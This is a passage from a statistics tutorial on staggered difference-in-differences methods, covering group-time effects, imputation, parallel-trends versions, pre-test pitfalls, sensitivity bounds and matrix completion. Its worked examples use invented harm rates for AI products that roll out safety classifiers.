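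Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start by deciding what to estimate. Their building block is the group-time effect ATT(g,t), the average effect in month $t$ on the cohort that launched in month $g$. With never-treated products as the comparison, it equals

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid C = 1].$$

$E$ is an average, $G = g$ selects the cohort that launched in month $g$, and $C = 1$ selects the never-treated products. The baseline is always $g-1$, the last month before that cohort's launch. The first term is the cohort's total change since the baseline, and the second is the comparison group's change over the same months.

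For the three products the calculations are:

- A in month 2: (19 − 20) − (11 − 10) = −2
- A in month 3: (17 − 20) − (12 − 10) = −5
- A in month 4: (15 − 20) − (13 − 10) = −8
- B in month 4: (31 − 32) − (13 − 12) = −2

Each matches the true effect, and their average is −4.25. B's month-4 change never meets A's, so A's growing effect has nothing to contaminate.

If parallel trends hold only among products with similar characteristics, such as user age, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can give more weight to comparison products that resemble the treated cohort.

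### Never-treated or not-yet-treated

To estimate A's effects in months 2 and 3, the analyst could also use B as a comparison, since B doesn't get the classifier until month 4. Sant'Anna gives the formula for this, in which the second average covers every other product that doesn't have the measure in month $t$.

Adding B to the comparison group makes the estimate less sensitive to chance variation in C. Suppose C happened to record 13 in month 2 instead of 11. With C alone, A's estimated effect is −1 − 3 = −4. With B and C together, the average change in the comparison group is 2, so the estimate is −3, which is closer to the true −2. Adding not-yet-treated products helps most when few products never get the measure.

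Never-treated products may also be unusual. A company usually has a reason for leaving a product out. Perhaps it is an internal tool with few hostile users, in which case its harm rate might hardly change when a new trick spreads among users of the public app. Products scheduled to get the safety measure later may be more like those that got it first, as *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) notes.

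But the same paper also warns that units due for treatment later may change their behaviour when they see the policy arrive elsewhere, which makes never-treated units the safer comparison. Suppose B's team knows that the classifier is coming and tightens the product's hidden instructions in month 3, which lowers that month's rate from 32 to 29. B and C together now rise by an average of only 0.5 between months 1 and 3, so A's estimated effect in month 3 becomes −3 − 0.5 = −3.5, against a true −5. Using C alone would still give −5. Dropping B as a comparison wouldn't correct the estimate for B itself, because the classifier has already influenced B's baseline month.

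The choice of comparison products also changes how much the analyst must assume. If C is the only comparison, the analyst must assume that A and B, from their own launch dates onward, would each have followed the same trend as C without the measure. Using B as a comparison too adds the assumption that B followed that trend in months 2 and 3, before its launch.

A comparison group of not-yet-treated products also shrinks over time. Product A can be compared with B and C in months 2 and 3, but only with C in month 4. If A's estimated effect jumped in month 4, that might be due to losing B. Freedman and colleagues suggest keeping the same comparison products throughout when the aim is to trace an effect over time.

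Deng and Kang (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Treatment Effects*, instead add up month-to-month changes, using every product still untreated in each month as a comparison. For A in month 4, this means comparing A with B and C for the first two changes and with C alone for the last. This method uses B's data from before B was treated, but Deng and Kang caution that this does not by itself make the estimate more precise.

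The choice between never-treated and not-yet-treated comparison groups sometimes hardly matters. Sant'Anna's slides estimate how much the American Medicaid expansion raised health insurance coverage among low-income adults without children. The estimate is 7.5 percentage points with never-treated states, 7.6 with not-yet-treated states, and 7.4 even with TWFE. Because 23 states expanded together in 2014, only eight more had done so by 2019, and 16 never did, already-treated states had little chance to distort the result. A company that covers its products one by one until none is left shouldn't expect such agreement. In that case, I would estimate the effect both ways and treat a large gap as a reason to look at what the later adopters were doing.

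### One number from many effects

A company with 20 launch dates and 24 months of data could have hundreds of group-time effects, so it needs summaries. Callaway and Sant'Anna average them by cohort, by calendar period or by time since launch. Applied to the same four correct effects, with A and B counted as equal in size, these give different totals:

| Way of averaging (invented data) | Intermediate averages | Overall |
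|---|---|---|
| Every treated product-month equally | none | −4.25 |
| By cohort | A −5; B −2 | −3.5 |
| By calendar month | month 2 −2; month 3 −5; month 4 −5 | −4 |
| By time since launch | launch month −2; one month on −5; two months on −8 | −5 |

All of these totals are valid. The average by cohort weights each launch equally, however long ago it happened. Callaway and Sant'Anna prefer it when the launch order was deliberate, because early cohorts contribute more product-months and may benefit most. The average by calendar month suits questions about particular periods, such as whether the classifier helped during an election. The average by time since launch shows whether the effect builds or fades, but gives more weight to the few cohorts with a long record.

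The average by time since launch can mislead because the mix of products changes from month to month. In the table, both products contribute to the launch month, but only A contributes to the later ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna construct an example in which every cohort's effect shrinks over time, yet the average appears to grow because the early cohorts have the largest effects and are the only ones left at long durations. A company that covers its most dangerous products first could easily produce this pattern. Following a fixed set of cohorts, all with enough months after launch, avoids the problem. In the three-product table, that would leave only A for a three-month path.

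### Filling in the untreated outcomes

Borusyak and colleagues approach the problem through the missing cells. Their imputation estimator has three steps.

1. Fit $Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t$ to the untreated product-months only. The table has eight of them: A in month 1, B in months 1 to 3, and C in all four months. They give product effects of 20, 30 and 10 and month effects of 0, 1, 2 and 3.
2. Add the matching product and month effects to predict each missing untreated outcome, then subtract the prediction from the observed rate. The gaps are 19 − 21 = −2, 17 − 22 = −5 and 15 − 23 = −8 for A, and 31 − 33 = −2 for B.
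3. Average the gaps with whatever weights suit the question. Equal weights give −4.25.

The first step doesn't use treated outcomes, so a growing effect can't bias the month effects as it does in TWFE. The analyst also chooses the weights in the third step explicitly, whereas in TWFE they result from fitting the regression.

The imputation estimator and Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator agree when the data are perfect but differ when they are noisy, because the imputation estimator uses every month before launch as a baseline and Callaway and Sant'Anna's uses only the last one. Suppose B's month-3 rate was 35 instead of 32 because of one bad week. Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula takes 35 as B's baseline and gives an effect of (31 − 35) − (13 − 12) = −5. The imputation estimator adds the average gap between B and C over months 1 to 3, which is 21, to C's 13 and predicts 34 for B in month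 4. Its estimate is 31 − 34 = −3, which is closer to the true effect of −2.

Borusyak and colleagues prove that no other linear unbiased estimator is more precise than theirs if the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated across product-months. In their tax-rebate data, Sun and Abraham's estimator gave confidence intervals 2 to 3.5 times as long as theirs.

Harm rates may not meet that condition. If B's jump to 35 came from a jailbreak that continued to work, its untreated rate in month 4 would have been 36, and the true effect would be −5. The last month before launch would then be the better baseline, and using older months would bias the estimate. Using them also requires assuming that parallel trends held throughout the earlier period, not just from the last month before launch. Imputation helps more when a company has a long history of harm rates that fluctuate around a stable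 level than when its products' rates diverge for months at a time.

The two approaches are closely related. Borusyak and colleagues show that any linear estimator that stays unbiased no matter how the effects vary is a form of imputation, though it may be less efficient. For example, when Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula compares A with C in month 4, it implicitly predicts A's untreated rate as 20 + 3 = 23. Matrix completion keeps the same three steps but replaces the simple model in the first step.

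### Three related regressions

In *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), Sun and Abraham fix this by estimating separate event-study coefficients for each cohort and then averaging them, weighted by cohort size. In the example where B's launch effect was −6, the estimates are −2 for A and −6 for B in the launch month, and the false trend disappears because the estimates for every month before launch are zero.

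Stacked regression builds a separate dataset for each launch date, containing the newly treated cohort and products that stay untreated throughout a fixed window around the launch. The month-2 dataset could hold A, B and C, while the month-4 dataset would hold only B and C. The analyst then stacks the datasets and runs one regression with separate product and period effects for each dataset. Freedman and colleagues note that this removes the forbidden comparisons, but the regression still determines the weights unless the analyst corrects them. The same product can also appear in several datasets, which affects the standard errors.

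Wooldridge's extended regression keeps the TWFE equation but replaces the single $\tau$ with a separate coefficient for each cohort in each treated month. For the invented table, the four coefficients are −2, −5, −8 and −2. According to Borusyak and colleagues, this regression gives the same estimates as the imputation estimator for many common averages when no product-months are missing. TWFE's error therefore comes from using one coefficient for many effects, and the product and month effects can stay in the equation.

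### When every product has the measure

All these methods need an untreated product in the month under study. Without product C, both remaining products would have the classifier from month 4 on, and no comparison could separate its effect from whatever else happened in those months.

| If the untreated rates rose between months 1 and 4 by | Effect on A in month 4 | Effect on B in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
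| 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | −2 |
| 6 | −11 | −5 |

Each row fits the observed rates of 15 and 31 exactly. More data on A and B in month 4 wouldn't help, because there would still be no untreated product to compare them with. The company can still learn that the classifier lowered A's rate by 6 more than it lowered B's, because subtracting one product's change from the other's removes the unknown change common to both. But it can't tell whether the classifier had any effect on B's rate.

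*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives the standard advice to drop the periods in which no untreated group remains. That leaves A's effects in months 2 and 3, measured against B, and they average −3.5. Products that already had the measure when the data begin must also be dropped, because they have no untreated month to serve as a baseline.

An event-study regression would still report an effect for month 4 by assuming that B's launch effect equals A's. Both are −2 in the invented data, so the regression correctly gives −8 for A, but A and B alone can't be used to check the assumption. Borusyak and colleagues call such results spurious identification. They show that without never-treated products, the gap between the first and last launch limits how long after launch the data can reveal an effect. A company that covers all its products within six weeks can't use this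 design to learn whether the measure still works after six months.

Launching the measure later in one product would extend the period in which a comparison is possible, but that product's users would go without the measure for longer. Randomizing the launch order can make the comparison fairer, but there will still be no untreated product to compare against once every product has the measure.

### Measures that are switched off again

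Everything so far has assumed that a product keeps a safety measure once it has it, but companies sometimes withdraw one, for instance after complaints that a filter blocks harmless requests. The measure's launch date is then not enough to show when the product had it.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, explain how to extend the group-time approach to measures that switch on and off. The analyst groups products by their whole sequence of months with the measure on and off, and compares each group with products that never had the measure. But if every product starts without the measure, four months allow eight sequences and twelve allow 2,048, so most groups would contain one product or none.

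One solution is to assume no carryover, meaning that the measure affects harm only while it is on. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator uses this assumption to compare products whose status changes between two consecutive months with products whose status stays the same. It estimates the effect at the moment of change. For the original table, it would give −2, the launch-month effect for both A and B, and would leave out the later growth.

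No carryover is a strong assumption for a safety measure. Suppose A's classifier is turned off in month 4, but the abusive users it drove away don't come back, so A's rate is 20 instead of the 23 it would have been without the classifier. An analyst who counts A as untreated again might use it as a comparison for B. Between month 1, when no product had the classifier, and month 4, B's rate rises by 1, C's rises by 3 and A's doesn't change. Comparing B with C alone gives the correct effect of −2, while comparing B with the average of A and C gives −0.5. Baker and colleagues describe a milder assumption, that effects may last for a number of periods the researcher specifies. The analyst would then have to wait that long after the classifier is turned off before using A as an untreated product.

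Another option is to count a product as treated from its first launch, even if the classifier is later withdrawn. A's effect in month 4 is then (20 − 20) − (13 − 10) = −3, the benefit that remained after the withdrawal. Averaged over A's three months, the effect is about −3.3. This approach estimates the effect of deciding to launch, including any later withdrawal, which usually differs from the effect of keeping the classifier on.

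## Parallel trends in a safety rollout

The corrected estimators recovered the true effects in the invented table because every product's untreated harm rate rose by 1 a month. Comparing a newly treated product only with untreated ones removes the error that TWFE adds, but the estimate is still wrong if the treated product's rate would have changed by a different amount without the safety measure. With staggered launches, the analyst also has to state which products' untreated rates would have changed by the same amount, and in which months.

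### Three versions of the assumption

Marcus and Sant'Anna (2020), in *The role of parallel trends in event study settings*, distinguish three versions of parallel trends.

| Version | Without the measure, average harm rates would have changed equally in | Estimators that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Never-treated | each cohort and the never-treated products, from that cohort's launch onward | Callaway and Sant'Anna's, with never-treated comparisons |
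| Not-yet-treated | each cohort and the products still untreated, from that cohort's launch onward | Callaway and Sant'Anna's, with not-yet-treated comparisons |
| All periods | all cohorts and never-treated products, in every month | Imputation; de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's |

Sun and Abraham also state the all-periods version. But when never-treated units serve as the comparison, their estimator effectively uses only the never-treated version, according to *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie, 2025).

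The never-treated version concerns only outcomes that nobody observes. The not-yet-treated version adds the condition that later cohorts followed the same trend as the never-treated group before their own launches. Marcus and Sant'Anna point out that the data can contradict this condition, because all of these groups are still untreated during that time. The all-periods version adds more testable conditions by also requiring that every group followed the same trend before the first launch.

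If the extra conditions hold, they make the estimates more precise. Chen and colleagues use them to decide how much weight each earlier month and each comparison group should get. In simulations based on American labour-market and company data, this often improved precision by more than 40%. But each added condition may be false, and Marcus and Sant'Anna point out that with many launch dates, the number of conditions can approach the number of observations.

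The choice of parallel trends assumption can change a study's conclusion. An earlier study found that when American states took over management of the Clean Water Act from the federal government, violations fell more in states with a long history of corruption. Marcus and Sant'Anna found the same pattern when they used corrupt and non-corrupt states together as comparisons, but essentially no evidence of it when they allowed the two kinds of state to have different underlying trends. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to compare a consumer app only with other consumer apps or with its business products too.

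### Launches that follow an incident

Companies often launch a safety measure because harm has just risen. Suppose a product's harm rate is 20 per 10,000 in month 1 and jumps to 30 in month 2, when a jailbreak goes viral. It would return to 20 in month 3 as users lose interest. The company responds with a classifier in month 3, and the classifier does nothing. If a comparison product stays at 10 throughout, difference-in-differences gives

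(20 − 30) − (10 − 10) = −10.

The whole estimated effect comes from the spike ending. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, note that the parallel trends assumption rules out this kind of launch. Their example is American divorce law, where the assumption would fail if states relaxed the law after a local rise in divorces. Labour economists call the reverse pattern Ashenfelter's dip. People tend to join job-training schemes after their earnings have dropped, and some of those earnings would have recovered without training.

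As with B's jump in the previous section, a longer baseline helps only if the spike was temporary. If it was, then with five months at 20 before the jump, the false effect shrinks to −1.7. But if the jailbreak would have kept working and the classifier brought the rate down from 30 to 20, the true effect is −10, and the estimate with the longer baseline is still −1.7.

A spike in one product can also distort the estimate for another. In the invented three-product table, suppose B's rate had jumped to 42 in month 3 instead of reaching 32, and that B got the classifier in month 4 because of that jump. An analyst who uses B and C as comparisons for A would subtract their average rise of 7 from A's change of −3 and get −10, when the true effect is −5. Using only C as the comparison would give the correct estimate.

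The danger is smaller when the company set its launch dates months ahead, and randomizing the dates removes it on average. An analyst therefore needs to know when each product got the measure and why the company chose that date.

### Bundled changes and displaced users

Companies may also release a new model and a classifier together. If the classifier lowers a product's harm rate by 2 and the new model lowers it by 3, the difference-in-differences estimate of the classifier's effect is −5. If the new model instead raises harm by 3, the estimate is +1 and the classifier looks harmful. More months of data don't help while both changes stay in place. A comparison product that got the new model without the classifier would help. In the first case, its rate would change by −3, and subtracting that from the treated product's −5 gives the correct −2, provided the model has the same effect in both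 products.

Displacement is the spillover described earlier, in which blocked users take their requests to another product. Suppose products A and C have 10,000 conversations each, with 30 harmful ones in A and 10 in C. The classifier stops 10 in A, but 4 of those users succeed in C instead. Ignoring the small change in total conversations, A's rate falls from 30 to 20 and C's rises from 10 to 14, so the estimate is

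(20 − 30) − (14 − 10) = −14.

The true effect on A's rate is −10, but the company has prevented only 6 harmful conversations. If C had 50,000 conversations, the same 4 cases would raise its rate by only 0.8, and the estimate would be −10.8. A larger comparison group therefore brings the estimate closer to the effect on A without changing the number of cases the company has prevented.

Crime researchers often worry about displacement too. Hoshino and Nakano (2026), in *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Difference*, re-analysed a study of car theft in Buenos Aires after police took up posts outside Jewish institutions in July 1994. The 37 protected blocks had about 0.078 fewer thefts per block per month than the 839 unprotected blocks in the data, and 0.081 fewer than the 452 blocks more than two blocks away. If thieves had moved to nearby blocks, including those blocks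 in the comparison should have made the reduction look larger, but it did not.

But that is weak evidence against displacement. The police prevented about three thefts a month in total. If all of them had moved to the 161 nearest blocks, the average over the 839 blocks would have risen by less than 0.004, far below the standard error of about 0.024. A company can look for displacement more directly by tracking blocked accounts in its other products, although it will miss users who open new accounts or go to a competitor.

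### Early reactions and uneven adaptation

In the earlier example of anticipation, abusive users left before launch, which hid part of the benefit. Users can also rush to misuse the product before a measure takes effect. If announcing a filter causes the harm rate to surge from 20 to 25 in the month before launch, and the rate then returns to 20, a useless filter appears to have lowered harm by 5. Dating the treatment from the announcement, as described earlier, moves the baseline to before the surge, but the analyst then has to assume parallel trends over a longer period.

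When attackers adapt faster in one product than in another, the error in the difference-in-differences estimate grows every month. Suppose a new jailbreak technique raises the untreated harm rate by 3 a month in product A, a public app, and by 1 a month in product C. A classifier launches in A in month 2 and lowers A's rate by 5 in every month from then on.

| Invented data | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
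|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without the classifier | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| A as observed | 20 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Estimated effect | | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The estimates make the classifier appear to stop working and then raise harm rates, although its effect never changes. Matrix completion allows products to respond to a shared shock by different amounts. If attackers instead learn to get around the classifier itself, its real effect shrinks, and the estimate should shrink too.

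### Levels and logarithms

An analyst who uses the logarithm of the harm rate compares percentage changes. Suppose a jailbreak raises the harm rate by half everywhere, from 20 to 30 in A and from 10 to 15 in C. The trends are parallel in logarithms because both rates rose by the same percentage. In levels, A rose by 10 and C by 5, so a safety measure that had no effect in A would appear to have raised its harm rate by 5.

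If both rates rise by 5 instead, the trends are parallel in levels but not in logarithms. A's rate rises from 20 to 25, a factor of 1.25, and C's rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Since 1.25/1.5 = 0.83, comparing logarithms makes the same useless measure appear to cut harm by 17%. *Patterns of Effects and Sensitivity Analysis for Differences-in-Differences* (Keele, Small and colleagues, 2019) gives a schematic example in which the groups start at different levels, both change, and taking logarithms removes most of the apparent effect.

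Both versions can hold in special cases, such as when the products start at the same rate or when untreated rates don't change over time. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that, in general, parallel trends must hold for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes. Without the safety measure, the share of products below any given harm rate would have to change by the same amount in the treated and comparison groups from one month to the next. This is equivalent to each group being a mixture of units whose outcome distribution is the same in every group but may change over time, and units whose distribution never changes but may differ between groups. The paper considers this implausible when units have both lasting differences and shared shocks, as most AI products would.

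The choice should depend on what drives harm. If a jailbreak makes each hostile user more successful, harm will rise more where there are more hostile users, so equal percentage changes are the better guess. If a news story sends similar numbers of new hostile users to products of similar size, equal additions are more plausible. An analyst who assumes equal percentage changes can still report the effect in harmful conversations rather than percentages, by multiplying A's earlier rate of 20 by C's growth of 1.5 and comparing the result, 30, with A's actual later rate. This also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when A's rate is zero, but it fails if C's earlier rate was zero.

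### Reading the months before launch

With several months of data before launch, an analyst can check whether the gap in harm rates between treated and comparison products was steady. An event-study plot shows this gap month by month, relative to a baseline, usually the last month before launch. If the pre-launch points lie near zero, the groups were moving together.

Some newer software draws these plots in a way that can mislead. Suppose the measure does nothing and the gap falls by 1 every month, both before and after launch. If every point shows the difference from the last pre-launch month, the plot is a straight line. But if each pre-launch point shows only the change since the previous month, those points all sit at −1, while the post-launch points, still measured from the last pre-launch month, run −1, −2, −3. The plot is flat until launch and then bends downward, as if the measure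 had started to work. Roth (2024) warns that newer methods can produce such a kink where a TWFE event study shows a straight line.

Even a correct plot can fail to reveal a real drift if the estimates are noisy. Suppose the estimated monthly change before launch has a standard error of 2 per 10,000. A test at the 5% level would miss a downward drift of 4 per 10,000 a month about half the time. If that drift continued after launch, a measure with no effect would appear to lower harm by 4 per 10,000 in its first month and by 8 in its second.

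Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, measured how much this matters in published research. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, and 12 met his criteria for analysis. For each, he calculated the steady drift that the usual check would catch half the time. In the worst case, that drift caused a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out. His sample includes only published papers, which may have passed the check because their tests were weak, and his main calculations cover only straight-line drifts.

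A company would usually have far less data than economists do, since few companies have even 100 separate products. Even with 1,000 units, a test in the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time.

More data from before the rollout doesn't always help, either. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where parallel trends before 2019 would reveal very little. Similarly, two calm years before a viral jailbreak don't show what would have happened after it without the safety measure.

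### Reporting only when the test passes

Testing can also make the remaining bias worse. Suppose the true gap in harm rates between a treated and a comparison product is 12 in the first month, 10 in the second and 8 in the third, when the safety measure launches and has no effect. With the second month as the baseline, the pre-launch difference is 12 − 10 = 2 and the false effect is 8 − 10 = −2. If noise raises the second month's measured gap to 12, the pre-launch difference is zero and the test passes, but the false effect doubles to 8 − 12 = −4.

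For one pre-launch coefficient, Roth's general formula is

$$E[\hat\beta_{post} \mid \text{pass}] = \tau + \delta + \lambda\left(E[\hat\beta_{pre} \mid \text{pass}] - E[\hat\beta_{pre}]\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect, $\delta$ is the bias from the drift, and $\lambda$ is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the pre-launch estimate. With equal, independent noise each month, $\lambda$ is one half. If the true pre-launch coefficient is 2 but averages 1 among the studies that pass, keeping only those studies adds ½(1 − 2) = −0.5 to the bias of −2.

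In the 12 papers Roth reviewed, a difference in trends that a pre-trends test would catch half the time usually caused more bias among estimates that passed the test than among all estimates. For the first period after treatment, the extra bias was as much as 103% of the bias without testing. When trends really are parallel, an ordinary two-sided test adds no bias.

Abadie and colleagues still favour testing, because it removes some bad studies. If half of 100 rollouts have drifts, and a test catches half of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound rollouts, about 72 pass. Of these, 25 have drifts, so the flawed share falls from 50% to 34%. Average bias also falls, unless the flawed rollouts that pass are at least 45% more biased than flawed rollouts in general. In simulations modelled on the divorce data, testing reduced the bias of event-study regressions.

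This argument holds only if a fair number of rollouts are sound. If 95 of the 100 had drifts, 91% of those that passed would still be flawed. A company that launches measures mainly in response to incidents may be close to that situation.

When Abadie and colleagues tested 14 pre-launch coefficients one at a time, at least one looked significant in 43% of simulated datasets even though the trends were parallel. Adjusting for the number of tests lowered that rate to about 15%. A bootstrap version, which builds its cutoff from resampled data, had the intended 5% false-alarm rate but caught only 31% of the drifts. Borusyak and colleagues run their test on untreated observations only, and show that inference after a pass remains valid if trends are parallel and the errors are uncorrelated with equal variance. Abadie and colleagues found that this doesn't protect against studies that pass when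 trends aren't parallel. Under a steady drift, the imputation estimator can even be more biased, because its baseline averages over months further from launch.

### Choosing the comparison that fits best

Analysts often have several possible comparison groups and pick the one whose earlier outcomes best match the treated product's. Hoshino and Nakano show that this can produce false positives even when every candidate satisfies parallel trends. In one simulation with five candidates and no true effect, they chose the best-fitting group and reported the result only if it passed a pre-trend test. The usual 5% test then found an effect in 20.87% of reported results. When they chose the comparison group in advance and applied the same pre-trend test, the rate was 5.01%.

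The problem therefore came almost entirely from choosing among the candidates rather than from the pre-trend test. Correcting for the pre-trend test alone left the rate at 20.70%, while the full correction brought it down to 5.06%. The full correction reruns the ranking and the pre-trend test for other possible values of the estimated effect, finds which values would have led to the same report, and compares the actual estimate with those. When the five candidates' estimates depended on nearly the same shocks, the rate was only 5.33% even without correction, so the number of candidates matters less than how different they are.

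In the Buenos Aires data, the pool of all 839 unprotected blocks fitted best. The usual 95% interval for the change in thefts is −0.124 to −0.031, which indicates a fall. Correcting for the choice of pool widens the interval to −0.123 to 0.043, which includes zero. In a study of American community health centres, the corrected interval still indicated a fall in deaths.

The correction can give strange answers when the choice between comparisons was close. One version estimated that employment rose by 3.9 percentage points after Tennessee removed many adults from its public health insurance programme, but the corrected interval ran from 8 to 698. Anyone who picks comparison products after seeing the data must also be able to list every candidate and the exact rule for choosing. Naming the comparison products before looking at their harm rates is simpler. Neither approach protects against a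 comparison product whose untreated harm rate would have moved differently from the treated product's after launch.

### Bounding the violation

Instead of asking whether trends were exactly parallel, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth ask how far they would have to diverge after launch to overturn the result. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap in untreated harm rates between treated and comparison products in month $t$, relative to the last month before launch. Their relative-magnitudes restriction limits each monthly change after launch:

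$$|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le \bar M \times \text{(largest monthly change before launch)}.$$

*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* explains that setting $\bar M = 0$ means assuming parallel trends after launch whatever happened before it, while setting $\bar M = 1$ allows deviations from parallel trends after launch to be as large as the largest one before it.

Suppose product A had a longer history before launch, and its largest monthly deviation from the comparison products was 1. With $\bar M = 1$, the untreated gap could have shifted by 1 in the first treated month, by 2 in total by the second, and by 3 by the third. Before allowing for sampling error, the bounds on A's effects are:

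| Treated month (invented data) | Estimate | Range when $\bar M = 1$ | $\bar M$ at which the range reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | −3 to −1 | 2 |
| Second | −5 | −7 to −3 | 2.5 |
| Third | −8 | −11 to −5 | 2.7 |

The conclusion that the classifier lowered harm in the second treated month therefore holds as long as later deviations from parallel trends are less than 2.5 times the largest earlier one. Possible deviations add up over time, so an effect that stayed at −2 would have a range from −4 to 0 by the second month.

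Sampling error widens these ranges. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* notes that the resulting confidence sets tend to be larger when the pre-launch trends are uncertain. By contrast, noisy data make an ordinary pre-trend test easier to pass.

Rambachan and Roth's other restriction suits a gap that was already drifting steadily. It assumes the drift continues, but lets its slope change by at most $M$ each month. Suppose A's gap had been falling by 1 a month. At $M = 0$, it would have fallen by another 2 by the second treated month even without the classifier, so the estimate of −5 becomes −3. At $M = 0.5$, the estimate ranges from −4.5 to −1.5.

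Either restriction works only if pre-launch deviations are a fair guide to later ones. Displacement and a new model released with the classifier both begin at launch, so the earlier months don't show how large their effects might be. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that anticipation undermines the benchmark, because the analyst can't tell how much of a pre-launch deviation anticipation caused. If a true drift of +2 coincides with an early departure of abusive users that lowers the rate by 2, the measured deviation is zero, and the bounds shrink to a single, wrong number.

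Several recent methods use the same pre-launch information differently. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, set a limit on acceptable pre-launch deviations from parallel trends and report no effect estimate if the deviations exceed it. Otherwise, they assume that post-launch deviations are no worse than pre-launch ones and widen the confidence interval to allow for them. The interval remains valid after the data pass their test, but the method works only when there is a single launch date.

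Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, replace the worst case with a probability distribution over possible violations. The answer can be more informative, but it depends on that distribution.

de Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, ranks the post-launch change among the pre-launch ones. With 19 earlier changes, the post-launch change would have to be the largest of all 20 to count as significant at the 5% level. The method allows trends to diverge, provided the typical size of the divergence stays stable over time. That would fail for a launch that followed an unusual spike.

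### One set of bounds for each cohort

In a staggered rollout, analysts usually apply these bounds to an event study that averages over cohorts. Suppose one cohort's gap rose by 2 a month before launch and another's fell by 2. The average deviation is zero, so the bounds allow for no violation, although each cohort's estimate could be wrong by 2 in the first treated month. If one cohort launched late and has only one treated month in the data, the estimates for later months come only from the other cohort and include its full error.

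*Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a study of American minimum wages. Counties treated in 2007 supplied 64–100% of the weight in every pre-treatment period, but dropped out after the first treated year. The estimates for the third and fourth years came only from counties treated in 2004. An analyst who used the average would judge the 2004 counties largely by the earlier behaviour of the 2007 counties.

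Liu's method sets separate bounds for each cohort. It compares each cohort with the units that were still untreated when that cohort started treatment, and keeps the same comparison group even after some of those units start treatment. In simulations where violations of parallel trends differed between cohorts, its confidence sets contained the true effect as often as intended, while sets based on the averaged event study missed it far too often.

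The method needs at least two pre-launch periods for every cohort, and its confidence sets tend to be wider because noise no longer averages out across cohorts. Liu also warns that the method's measures of uncertainty can be unreliable when a cohort has few independent units. This is a serious limitation for a company whose cohorts often consist of one or two products.

### Extending the trend

Anteneh (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, gives a single estimate by extending the pre-launch gap instead of holding it flat. The simplest version assumes that the gap would have kept changing by the same amount each month. If $\gamma_t$ is the gap between a cohort that launched in month $g$ and the never-treated products, the predicted gap without the measure is

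$$\gamma_t(0) = (t-g+2)\,\gamma_{g-1} - (t-g+1)\,\gamma_{g-2}.$$

Suppose the gap was 14 and then 12 in the two months before launch, and 3 in the second treated month. Ordinary difference-in-differences uses 12 as the baseline and gives an effect of −9. Extending the straight line through 14 and 12 gives a predicted gap of 3 × 12 − 2 × 14 = 8, so the effect is −5. Higher-order versions allow curves but need at least one more pre-launch month for each added bend. Anteneh picks the simplest shape that the pre-launch data don't reject, and different cohorts can have different shapes. He applied the method to the American Medicaid expansion, where the earlier data clearly rejected a flat gap, and estimated that the expansion raised insurance coverage by about six percentage points.

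Extending a trend magnifies noise. In the example, an error of 1 in the last pre-launch gap changes the predicted gap by 3, compared with 1 in ordinary difference-in-differences. Fitting the line to many earlier months reduces this problem. But Anteneh acknowledges that no data can show whether the trend would have continued after launch.

Extending the pre-launch trend makes the error worse when a launch follows a spike. In the earlier example, the harm rate rose from 20 to 30 while the comparison stayed at 10, so the gap went from 10 to 20. A straight line predicts a gap of 30 in the launch month, but the actual gap was 10, so the false effect doubles from −10 to −20. Pre-launch rates of 20 and 30 could reflect either a spike or the start of a long climb, and the company's incident records are more likely than the harm rates to show which.

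## How matrix completion fills in the missing harm rates

Suppose a wave of jailbreaks raises the harm rate of product C, which never gets the safety measure, from 10 to 12 and then to 16 per 10,000 conversations. Product A responds to the same wave twice as strongly. Without a classifier its rates would be 20, 24 and 32, but it gets one in month 3 and records 26, so the true effect is −6. Parallel trends fails here, because A's untreated rate rises by 8 in month 3 while C's rises by 4. Difference-in-differences gives

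(26 − 24) − (16 − 12) = −2.

This calculation doesn't use the fact that product A's rate was twice C's in both months before the launch. If that ratio held in month 3, A's untreated rate would have been 2 × 16 = 32, and the effect is 26 − 32 = −6. Matrix completion looks for patterns like this across many products and months.

Taking logarithms would also give the right answer here, since both products' untreated rates grow by a third in month 3. But suppose a school holiday also adds 4 to every product's rate that month. C's rate is now 20. A's rate would have been 36 without the classifier and is 30 with it, so the true effect is still −6. In levels, the estimate is (30 − 24) − (20 − 12) = −2. With logarithms, the predicted rate is 24 × 20/12 = 40 and the estimate is −10.

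C's rise of 8 could come from the jailbreaks, the holiday or any mix of the two, so C alone isn't enough to separate their effects. A second never-treated product, D, makes this possible because it responds to jailbreaks four times as strongly as C.

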